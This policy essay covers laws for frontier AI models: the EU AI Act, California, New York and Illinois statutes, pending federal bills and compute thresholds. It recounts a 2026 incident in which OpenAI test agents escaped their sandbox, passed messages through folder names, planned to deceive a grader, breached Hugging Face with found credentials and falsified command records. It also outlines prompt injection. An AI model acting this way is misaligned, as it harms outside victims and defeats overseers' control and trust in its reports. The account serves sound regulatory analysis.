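# Regulating general-purpose AI models and frontier training runs, and making the rules enforceable

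## What the rules regulate and which laws are in play

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks, and companies can build them into many products. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. Most law that bears on AI governs particular uses, such as screening job applicants or reading medical scans, regardless of the software involved. Since 2023, governments have also begun to write rules for the models themselves and the companies that train them. The European Union and three US states have such laws. The US Congress has several bills, but none has become law.

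### From training run to product

A training run is the computation that produces a model. The company that trains the model, called the developer, sets up a neural network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Computers feed the network text, code and images, compare its prediction of the next piece with the actual one, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times over weeks or months. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run.

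The raw model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding the answers that people prefer, and setting it tasks that software can grade. This later training can make the model considerably more capable, and developers often continue it after the model is on sale.

A developer's staff usually start using a model before customers do. They may use it to write code, run experiments or help build its successor. The public may not know about this internal deployment. The developer can then release the model in one of two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it monitor for misuse, change the model or withdraw it. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download and alter, after which nobody can recall them. Other companies build the model into products that people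 and organizations use.

A rule can apply at any point on this chain. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold for the Act's strictest tier, and it may learn this during the training run. Most of the Act's other duties for models apply when the developer puts the model on the European market. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would apply earlier in the chain. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier developer as any company that has trained a large enough model or "initiated training" of one. The computing operations counted toward the size threshold include those used for later substantial modifications, and the duties also cover the developer's decisions about internal use.

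A regulator that intervenes early in the chain can still prevent most harms but knows little about what the model will be able to do. If it waits until release, it will have test results, but the developer may already have been running the model internally for months.

### Application rules and model rules

The AI Act contains rules of both sorts. An application rule covers a particular use of AI, whatever the underlying model. The Act's list of high-risk uses, for instance, includes software that employers use to target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. A company that sells such a tool must manage the tool's risks, keep technical documentation and design the tool so that a person can oversee it. The employer has separate duties. These rules apply whether the tool runs on a small program trained only on résumés or on a frontier model, but they would not apply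 to a recipe app that uses the same frontier model.

A model rule applies to the model, its training run or its developer, whatever the use, so the developer must comply even if no employer ever uses the model. The two kinds of rule both matter when a company builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model, because the toolmaker cannot document the model without information from its developer. The AI Act therefore requires the developer to give technical information to the companies that build on its model.

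Most AI bills in American states in 2025 dealt with one or two particular harms, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier*. California and New York were the first states to pass laws aimed at the developers of frontier models. Those laws concentrate on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping with a weapon that could kill many people, rather than on unfair hiring or bad medical advice.

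### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act followed the pattern of European product safety law and did not set out to regulate models. Under that pattern, the maker states what a product is for, and that purpose determines how strict the rules are. A general-purpose model has no particular purpose, unlike a toy or a résumé filter, so a developer could have sold one without triggering the draft's main duties. The whole burden would then have fallen on companies further down the supply chain, many of them small, that had no view into the model's training. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* still treats general-purpose AI as the awkward part of the Act, closer to a service than to a product.

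The member states' governments noticed the gap first. Their compromise text of late 2021 mostly confirmed that the rules did not cover general-purpose systems. By December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they had reversed their position and proposed extending some high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that a customer might put to a high-risk use. In June 2023, the European Parliament instead proposed separate duties for what it called foundation models, regardless of how they were used.

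In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct for models and binding law only for applications, partly out of concern for European developers such as Mistral. The December 2023 deal kept binding rules for models but divided them into two tiers. Every developer of a general-purpose model must provide basic documentation, and developers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk have further duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. The chapter on models was thus a late addition to a law about uses, and it has its own triggers, duties and enforcer, the Commission's AI Office.

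### The four parts of an enforceable rule

A rule needs four parts to make a company act against its wishes. The trigger is the test that decides which models or companies the rule covers. The duty is what the companies responsible must do. Detection is how someone outside the company learns of a breach, for example through an audit, an inspection or a tip from an employee. The consequence is the fine, lawsuit or stop order that follows. A stop order is an official order to halt or restrict the training, release or use of a model.

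The July version of the FRONTIER Act has all four elements. The basic trigger is training compute, with higher tiers for companies that earn and spend more. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, a policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. For detection, Rep. Lori Trahan lists yearly audits, mandatory incident reports and, for the largest developers, a government-licensed outside verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. The consequences are daily fines and, if a catastrophe looks imminent, an order from the Secretary of Commerce suspending the model.

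A rule is "paperwork-only" if its last two parts are missing or unused. Such a rule is easy to confuse with a disclosure rule, which a company can satisfy by writing, publishing or filing documents. But a disclosure rule isn't paperwork-only if an official checks the filings and fines companies for false ones, because all four parts are then in use. Even a demanding safety standard is paperwork-only if nobody inspects for compliance.

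A recent White House accord gives AI companies duties and provides some means of detecting breaches, but it sets no consequence for them. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in September 2026. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In December, each company agreed to form an internal safety-monitoring team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by the end of January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

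Advocates of binding law had predicted this kind of trouble. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and allied groups argued that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow. ARI (2026) wanted audits to be mandatory and independent. An auditor that a company hires voluntarily may still find real problems, but the company can narrow the auditor's access or end the contract, and no official can penalize it for that under the accord.

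### The European Union's law

The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not fine developers for breaking these duties until August 2, 2026. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Euronews, 2026) describes Brussels as the world's top AI regulator from that date. On paper the description is fair, because no other law in force gives a regulator comparable powers over general-purpose models.

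### The first American attempts

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to require developers to report very large training runs and the results of safety tests to the federal government. The Commerce Department proposed a regular reporting schedule in September 2024 but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

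California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue over violations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. One of his objections was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings, which is in effect an argument for application rules.

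Critics of SB 1047 argued that its compute threshold was likely to go out of date. The bill's veto influenced later state bills, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several of them moved toward transparency and away from liability.

### Three state laws

Newsom signed the successor, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, calls it the first US state law aimed specifically at advanced AI. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties.

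New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amended law closely follows California's and takes effect on January 1, 2027. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the remaining differences as minor but meaningful. A requirement for outside audits was dropped, which *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) attributes to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

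Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. An independent auditor must check each year whether a large developer has followed its own framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the effective date for the whistleblower rules and disclosures to the state, and January 1, 2028 for the framework and audit duties. As of December 2026, California's is the only one of the three laws in force.

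The three laws are otherwise similar. All of them set the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10^26 operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis of a national standard built from the states up, which it calls "reverse federalism," according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the statutes in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He defends their emphasis on disclosure, arguing that mandated transparency is the right place to start when the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a reasonable case for a light duty, but it doesn't excuse weak detection, because a published commitment binds a company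 only if somebody can tell whether the company kept it.

In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that some of these laws may face such a challenge. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so a court or Congress would have to do that.

### Washington in 2026

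Trump's own policy changed during 2026. An order in June set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers would give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order created no authority to approve or block a launch, as *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) stressed. In practice, the administration may have gone further than the order. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a bill that would require approval before release as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already did.

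Three federal bills were on the table by then, all of them with a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a power to block dangerous models:

- **The FRONTIER Act.** Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows it pending in committee. That version would have stopped states from adding frontier-safety duties of their own. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws standing, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Hashim and colleagues rate it the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.
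- **The MONITOR Act.** Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, presented this bill around the start of December. It would set up a licensing system, in which a developer of an advanced model needs approval before releasing it.
- **The SAFE AI Act.** Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19 and then a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and hold models to government standards. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the current texts. The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months.

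The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses, so the sponsors of all three bills will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

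## Why regulate the model and its training instead of each use

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the first full case for regulating the models themselves. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that such rules would bind and might also protect from smaller rivals. Most proposals at the time set rules for risky settings, such as policing or power grids. The paper describes these sector rules as valuable but likely to miss some of the gravest risks, because dangerous uses may occur outside the settings that regulators already watch. It gives three reasons: a model can turn out to have dangerous capabilities that nobody expected, its developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing it, and its capabilities can spread quickly to criminals and hostile governments.

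In 2023, severe risks from AI models were largely a forecast. "Frontier AI Regulation," published that year, said that existing models did not yet appear to pose severe risks to public safety, but that future models might, for example through unprecedented hacking ability or by evading human control through deception. Three years later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers during a test and tried to falsify the records of what they had done. There are now five arguments for regulating models, and they do not all support the same rule.

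### One flaw reaches many products

Many companies build products on the same model, and most of them cannot inspect its training or change its weights. The developer can correct a flaw once for all of them. Lawyers call the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the "least cost avoider". If the law should place the duty on that party, then the developer should be responsible for fixing the model.

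For example, in a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in an email, and an AI assistant that reads the email follows them and sends the user's private data to the attacker. Every email assistant built on the same model shares this weakness. Each company could write its own filter, but the developer can train the model to resist such attacks and pass the improvement on to all of them. This takes little work for the number of products it protects, though Anderljung and colleagues noted that attackers kept finding ways around such training.

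The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the broader idea that a developer can make a model safe. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that harm usually depends on context the model doesn't have. A phishing email can be an ordinary email about an urgent deadline with a link in it. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker never gives the model. To prevent its model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to prevent it from writing emails at all. They make the same point about biological weapons, since most of the questions a terrorist would ask also come up in ordinary laboratory work. They would put the defenses where attacks reach their targets, such as in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

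This is a strong objection to any rule that makes developers answerable for every misuse. But Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. They also accept that developers should train models to refuse some requests outright, such as those for sexual images of children. A short reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

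The least-cost test leads to much the same conclusion. A developer is best placed to fix defects in the model's behavior, while email providers, banks and laboratories are better placed to stop harm that depends on how someone uses harmless-looking output. A regulator of hiring software or medical devices has no power over the training that produced a defect, so even this narrower version of the argument supports a rule for the model itself.

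### Capabilities that nobody designed for a use

Regulating each use requires someone to foresee it. Developers don't choose all of a general-purpose model's capabilities in advance and can't test for every one, so any list of regulated uses will miss some dangerous capabilities. The people who exploit those capabilities won't register as users. Someone should therefore examine the model itself before anyone knows how people will use it.

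Anderljung and colleagues gave examples of unplanned capabilities: larger language models had fairly suddenly become able to do modular arithmetic, unscramble words or answer questions in Farsi. Researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are, but the argument doesn't depend on suddenness, because capabilities also grow after release. Users find better ways of prompting a model, companies retrain it on specialized data, and developers connect it to search engines and other tools.

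The 2026 incident was a more worrying example. OpenAI had trained some models to cooperate through an official collaboration tool. Agents, which are running copies of a model that can issue commands on a computer to complete a task, then began to leave each other messages in places not meant for them. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concluded from this that the models had probably generalized from their training. Groups of agents then reached goals that a single agent probably could not have reached, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

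This evidence supports testing models, but it also shows that a single test before release is not enough. A developer that examined one agent at a time would have missed what hundreds of them could do together. The developer would have to test the model with the same tools and number of agents it uses in practice, and test again when either changes.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own proposals come close to this. They expect testers to find ways to misuse any model they examine, so they would use such testing as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They say defenders should hear early, for example, if a model can take over an account, extract information and conceal its traces. They also want outsiders to lead the work, because a developer that finds a danger it can't fix must admit to releasing the model anyway. This is a reason to examine models, even though most of the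 resulting defenses would be elsewhere.

### Released weights cannot be recalled

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so a later stop order would not reach people who have removed the safeguards and run the model privately. Rules on applications still bind a hospital or an employer that uses the model, but they don't deter criminals. Any check meant to affect everyone must therefore come before release.

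Regulators may have little time to act before a model's weights spread. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that a thief can also take weights before a developer releases a model, so a duty to guard them has to start during development.

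The main objection is the burden on developers who deliberately publish weights. They cannot see who is using the model, suspend accounts or correct copies on other people's computers. A duty to monitor all use, or to keep the ability to shut down every copy, would amount to a ban on open release. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that open models lower prices and let academics study large models, which helps the public hold developers to account. But they favored delaying the release of potentially dangerous models until developers could show that release was safe, much as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the maker has fixed it.

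Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked, benefited from using a model with published weights. It hosts AI models and datasets, and after the break-in its staff wanted to use AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Here the missing context that Narayanan and Kapoor describe hindered the victim. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the staff switched to GLM-5.2, whose weights are published, and ran it on their own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Nvidia soon launched an alliance of more than 40 organizations to develop open security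 tools, partly out of frustration at this episode.

The episode shows that defenders may need a model they control, but not that publishing a model with the strongest hacking abilities would help defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a program that gives vetted defenders wider access to its models. Such programs could address part of the objection if companies can join before an attack, although the companies would still have to send their data to the provider.

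A sensible rule would look at marginal risk, the measure Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, which compares the danger of a new release with that of the models and other tools people already have. They and their colleagues found a low marginal risk from open models that automate the search for software vulnerabilities, and a substantial one from those that generate intimate images of people without consent. The vulnerability finding predates March 2024 and needs redoing, given what agents did in 2026. Regulating by marginal risk would still spare most open-weight developers, because their models are no more capable than those already available. It supports a check before release but not continuing duties that the developer cannot perform.

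### Harm can come before any product exists

Rules on applications start too late if a model can harm outsiders while its developer is still training it, testing it or using it internally, and some models never become products. Only a rule on the developer, the model or the training run can cover these stages. Until 2026, such early harm to outsiders was mostly hypothetical.

OpenAI measures its models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym. The agent must exploit a particular software vulnerability and retrieve hidden text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI switches off some of the usual safeguards so they don't mask what the model can do. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computing environments without direct internet access, but they could fetch software through a program called Artifactory.

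The trouble began during training in May 2026, when agents received tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach. One left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload a missing file, and others found such notes and added their own. By May 26, agents had exploited a vulnerability in Artifactory to reach the internet. Agents doing other work used login tokens exposed on the web to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI says an internal team noticed some of the unauthorized activity at about that time.

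In late June, agents taking the hacking test gained administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents' heavy activity caused an Artifactory outage on July 4. OpenAI then found the intrusion, closed the routes it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

The following day, OpenAI launched experiments with tens of thousands of agents. Some of them found a new way to communicate by writing messages into folder names. METR established that about 1,200 agents used this message board and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. Many of them had impossible tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198.

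Within hours, agents worked out how to compute the flags without doing the hacking. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated grader to check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI had not set up such a check. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials online and posted them on the board. The next day, agents uploaded a malicious dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to disclose secrets, then used a related weakness to run their own commands there. About 700 agents joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

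Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test on July 20, a week after it had ended, and announced this the next day.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, and they had so much material that they relied on AI for much of the analysis, so their counts are approximate. The basic events are better supported, because the credentials in OpenAI's files matched ones that Hugging Face had separately identified as stolen.

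OpenAI (2026) first said that its models had attacked Hugging Face to get the test solutions, but METR found that they did so mainly to learn how the grader worked. In either case, nobody had told the agents to attack a company, and they noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They also experimented with falsifying the record of their own commands, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small-scale falsifications.

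**None of the familiar rules on specific uses of AI would have applied.** The EU's list of high-risk uses does not include measuring a model's hacking ability. Rules for AI security products would protect the customers who buy them, but OpenAI was not selling anything and Hugging Face was not using the model. The agent that did most of the damage ran on a research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used and the company never meant to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, also took part, but with reduced safeguards and outside any product.

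General law applies to such an event, but criminal hacking laws usually require a person who intended the unauthorized access, and it's hard to identify one here. A lawsuit can lead to compensation or penalties afterward, and California has sued OpenAI over the incident. Neither kind of law specifies in advance how securely a developer must run a test.

The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws mostly familiar security lessons, apart from the attacker's speed and autonomy: isolating the machines that run untrusted code and keeping track of credentials. That seems right about the technical failures. But a law requiring developers to isolate their tests would apply whatever the model's eventual use, so it would regulate the model rather than its uses, even if it contained only ordinary security measures.

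The incident also supports Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect, because the model's surroundings strongly affected its behavior. When OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. In this case the developer controlled those surroundings, so a regulator concerned only with context would still have had to regulate the developer. OpenAI also traced part of the behavior to training, in which agents had earned rewards for cheating and for probing systems they were not supposed to touch.

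**Model rules can also start too late, because many of them apply at release.** The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI's agents broke out of a test that had been set up as a laboratory test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions*, also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

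Ordinary internal deployment is more likely to be covered. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point to a recital (an explanatory passage in the Act) that treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which can include the developer's own use. They read the separate exemption for scientific research narrowly, so it should not cover using AI to speed up commercial model development. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, considers the question open. Either way, the AI Office could not demand access to models until August 2, days after the incident became public, as Stan (2026) notes in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

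The state laws deal with internal use more directly. California's law and New York's both require large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and to send regulators confidential summaries every quarter. They also require a review before a developer uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but they don't define the word, so a prototype used by a few researchers might not qualify. A federal bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would forbid deploying models that had not gone through its evaluation program. Kwon and Casper found that the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban wouldn't cover a model kept inside the company.

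Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that no current policy would have required anyone to tell the public or the government about the incident. That may be too absolute, because Kwon and Casper describe reporting duties in California's law and the EU's code of practice that extend to internal models, and the EU code specifically covers serious cybersecurity breaches. But California's duty mostly concerns incidents involving death, injury or catastrophe, none of which happened here. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, and lawyers could argue over whether this was one of them. Toner is right that the public learned of the attack because two companies chose to disclose it.

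She proposes that developers run their pre-release tests on their best internal models at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, so these tests would cover a good deal of activity. Internal versions often have fewer safeguards and more access than public ones, including permission to change code or start training runs. The tests would need their own secure facilities, since a test caused the damage at Hugging Face.

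### Few companies to supervise

Training a frontier model is so expensive that only a few companies can do it, while a very large number of people and businesses use the results. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues put the cost of the most advanced models in the tens of millions of dollars and noted that running a finished model was vastly cheaper. A regulator with limited staff should concentrate on the developers, because it can examine a few of them more thoroughly than it can examine every user.

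The number of companies stays small only at the frontier. OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and about seven months later DeepMind had built a stronger one, Gopher. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. A rule for every model above a fixed capability level would therefore cover more developers over time. A rule that moved with the frontier would continue to cover only a few, but it would stop covering surpassed models that are still dangerous.

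The few companies are also not all in one country. GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face turned to, is Chinese. An American regulator can inspect OpenAI, but it has much less influence over a foreign company whose weights anyone can download. Supervising domestic developers is still worthwhile because they can cause accidents, as OpenAI did, but it doesn't control everything that domestic users can obtain.

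Some dangerous models aren't general-purpose. Anderljung and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for poisons instead of medicines, and it generated more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues still leave narrow models out of their definition of frontier AI. They think anyone who builds a model to maximize toxicity or the virulence of a pathogen intends the harm or can foresee it, so targeted laws should cover such models and liability is easier to establish.

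That reasoning is weaker for models built for a good purpose. The drug-discovery system was such a model until the researchers changed its goal. A regulator also can't count on a few large companies controlling the field. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, in November 2020, and two years later researchers published a similar model that needed much less training data. A rule for frontier developers would miss many models of this kind. An application rule for medicines would cover a drug designed with such a model, but not someone who used the same model to design a poison. Biological design models need their own rule, based on what they can do, along with controls on the materials a weapon-maker would have to buy.

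### The case for regulating only uses

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded Google Brain, made a more general objection during the 2024 debate over California's SB 1047, arguing that the law should regulate applications and leave the technology alone. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its maker can't ensure that nobody will use it to cause harm. If the law held the maker responsible for every use, fewer people would make motors. He thought broad liability for AI developers would likewise discourage useful work without identifying the dangerous applications.

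The comparison is a persuasive argument against unlimited liability for what customers do. It works less well for a developer's own conduct, because an AI model, unlike a motor, can break into another company's systems while its developer is testing it. Toner prefers to compare AI developers with chemical plants, trading firms and laboratories that handle deadly pathogens, all of which do work that can itself be dangerous. Governments supervise what those businesses do internally as well as what they sell.

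Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, has since defended a broader version of the skeptical view, that people can keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs. The Hugging Face incident is at least a warning against complacency about control. It doesn't refute their position, because better isolation and a quicker response to the June alert might have prevented the attack, and neither is drastic. But it does undermine the claim that rules about uses are enough, because the attack involved no regulated use.

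### Dividing the work between the two kinds of rule

A combined system would give each duty to whoever can carry it out. Developers would be responsible for how they train, test and secure their models, and companies that sell or use AI products would be responsible for those products' effects in a particular setting.

| Problem | What a model rule would require | What an application rule would require |
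|---|---|---|
| Agents escape during training or testing | Secure isolation, monitoring and incident reports | Nothing, because there is no application |
| A model gains an unexpected hacking ability | Tests before extensive internal use and before release, repeated after major changes | Stronger defenses in critical services |
| A developer plans to publish weights | An assessment of the added risk before release | The usual duties for companies that build products on the weights |
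| A hiring tool treats applicants unfairly | Technical information for the toolmaker | Tests of the tool and human oversight of its results |
| Criminals send phishing emails | Detection of suspicious accounts, if the developer hosts the model | Little, because criminals ignore such rules and email filters do most of the work |

Some problems need rules for both the model and its use. A hospital can test whether an AI assistant gives sound advice to its own patients, but it can't retrain the underlying model if the same error keeps recurring. The hospital needs a way to report the error and a developer with a duty to investigate. The developer may never learn about the error unless the hospital checks the assistant's advice.

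The division of duties also has to change when another company alters the model. If a business retrains published weights and removes their safeguards, the original developer can no longer correct the result, but the business can. The duties should then fall on the business, for the same least-cost reason that they first fell on the original developer.

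## How a law decides which models and companies it covers

A law that places duties on developers must define which developers it covers. Thousands of groups train AI models, and no legislature wants to put a university laboratory through the same process as OpenAI. Most model rules now in force therefore use training compute as their main trigger. Compute measures what went into training a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year fell below the compute threshold in the American state laws.

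### Estimating training compute

Engineers estimate the training compute of a language model with the formula C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (also called weights), and D is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting a token takes two, because the computer multiplies a number by each parameter and adds up the results. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more.

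Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

The result is nearly ten times the EU's 10^25 threshold for its strictest tier and just below the states' 10^26 threshold. The developer then adds reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. If this adds 20% to the original compute, the total rises to about 1.15 × 10^26, which exceeds the states' threshold as well.

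Later training could realistically add 20% to a model's compute. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) reported that industry observers put later training at 10% to 20% of a model's total compute, up from about 1% a few years earlier. Many expected the share to grow.

The formula works well on published cases. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models lists 405 billion parameters for the largest model, 15.6 trillion training tokens and 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is what the formula predicts. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these N should include only that fraction. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

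### Where the laws draw their lines

President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced the 10^26 figure to American policy and set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. California's SB 1047 then used 10^26 and added the condition that training cost at least $100 million. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, no research showed that models become especially dangerous at 10^26 operations. Most of the bill's supporters defended the number as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

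The three state laws enacted so far keep the threshold of 10^26 operations. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* gives California's wording, which counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a model above that threshold or started to. Most of the law's duties fall on *large* frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

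The EU has two compute thresholds. The first comes from guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, which treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. GPT-3, from 2020, would narrowly qualify. The threshold is indicative, so a weather model above it would still fall outside the rules because it can do only one kind of task.

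The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above its second line, 10^25, poses systemic risk. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The Act lists criteria for the Commission to consider, including test results, the size and quality of the training data, and the number of users. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once 10,000 registered businesses there have access to it. No American state law now in force lets an official designate a model by name.

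### Why lawmakers chose compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the case for using training compute to decide which models a law covers. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, because it has to plan the size of the model and its data. It can't easily reduce compute without making the model weaker, and outsiders can check the amount, at least in principle. Because more compute costs more money, a high threshold exempts small developers without a separate test.

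A training run of 10^26 operations is hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of the period, can perform about 10^15 operations per second and achieves perhaps 40% of that in training. The run would therefore keep about 32,000 of these chips busy for three months and cost about $140 million at $2 per chip per hour. A developer that rents the chips leaves records with its cloud provider, and one that owns them needs a large building and a lot of electricity.

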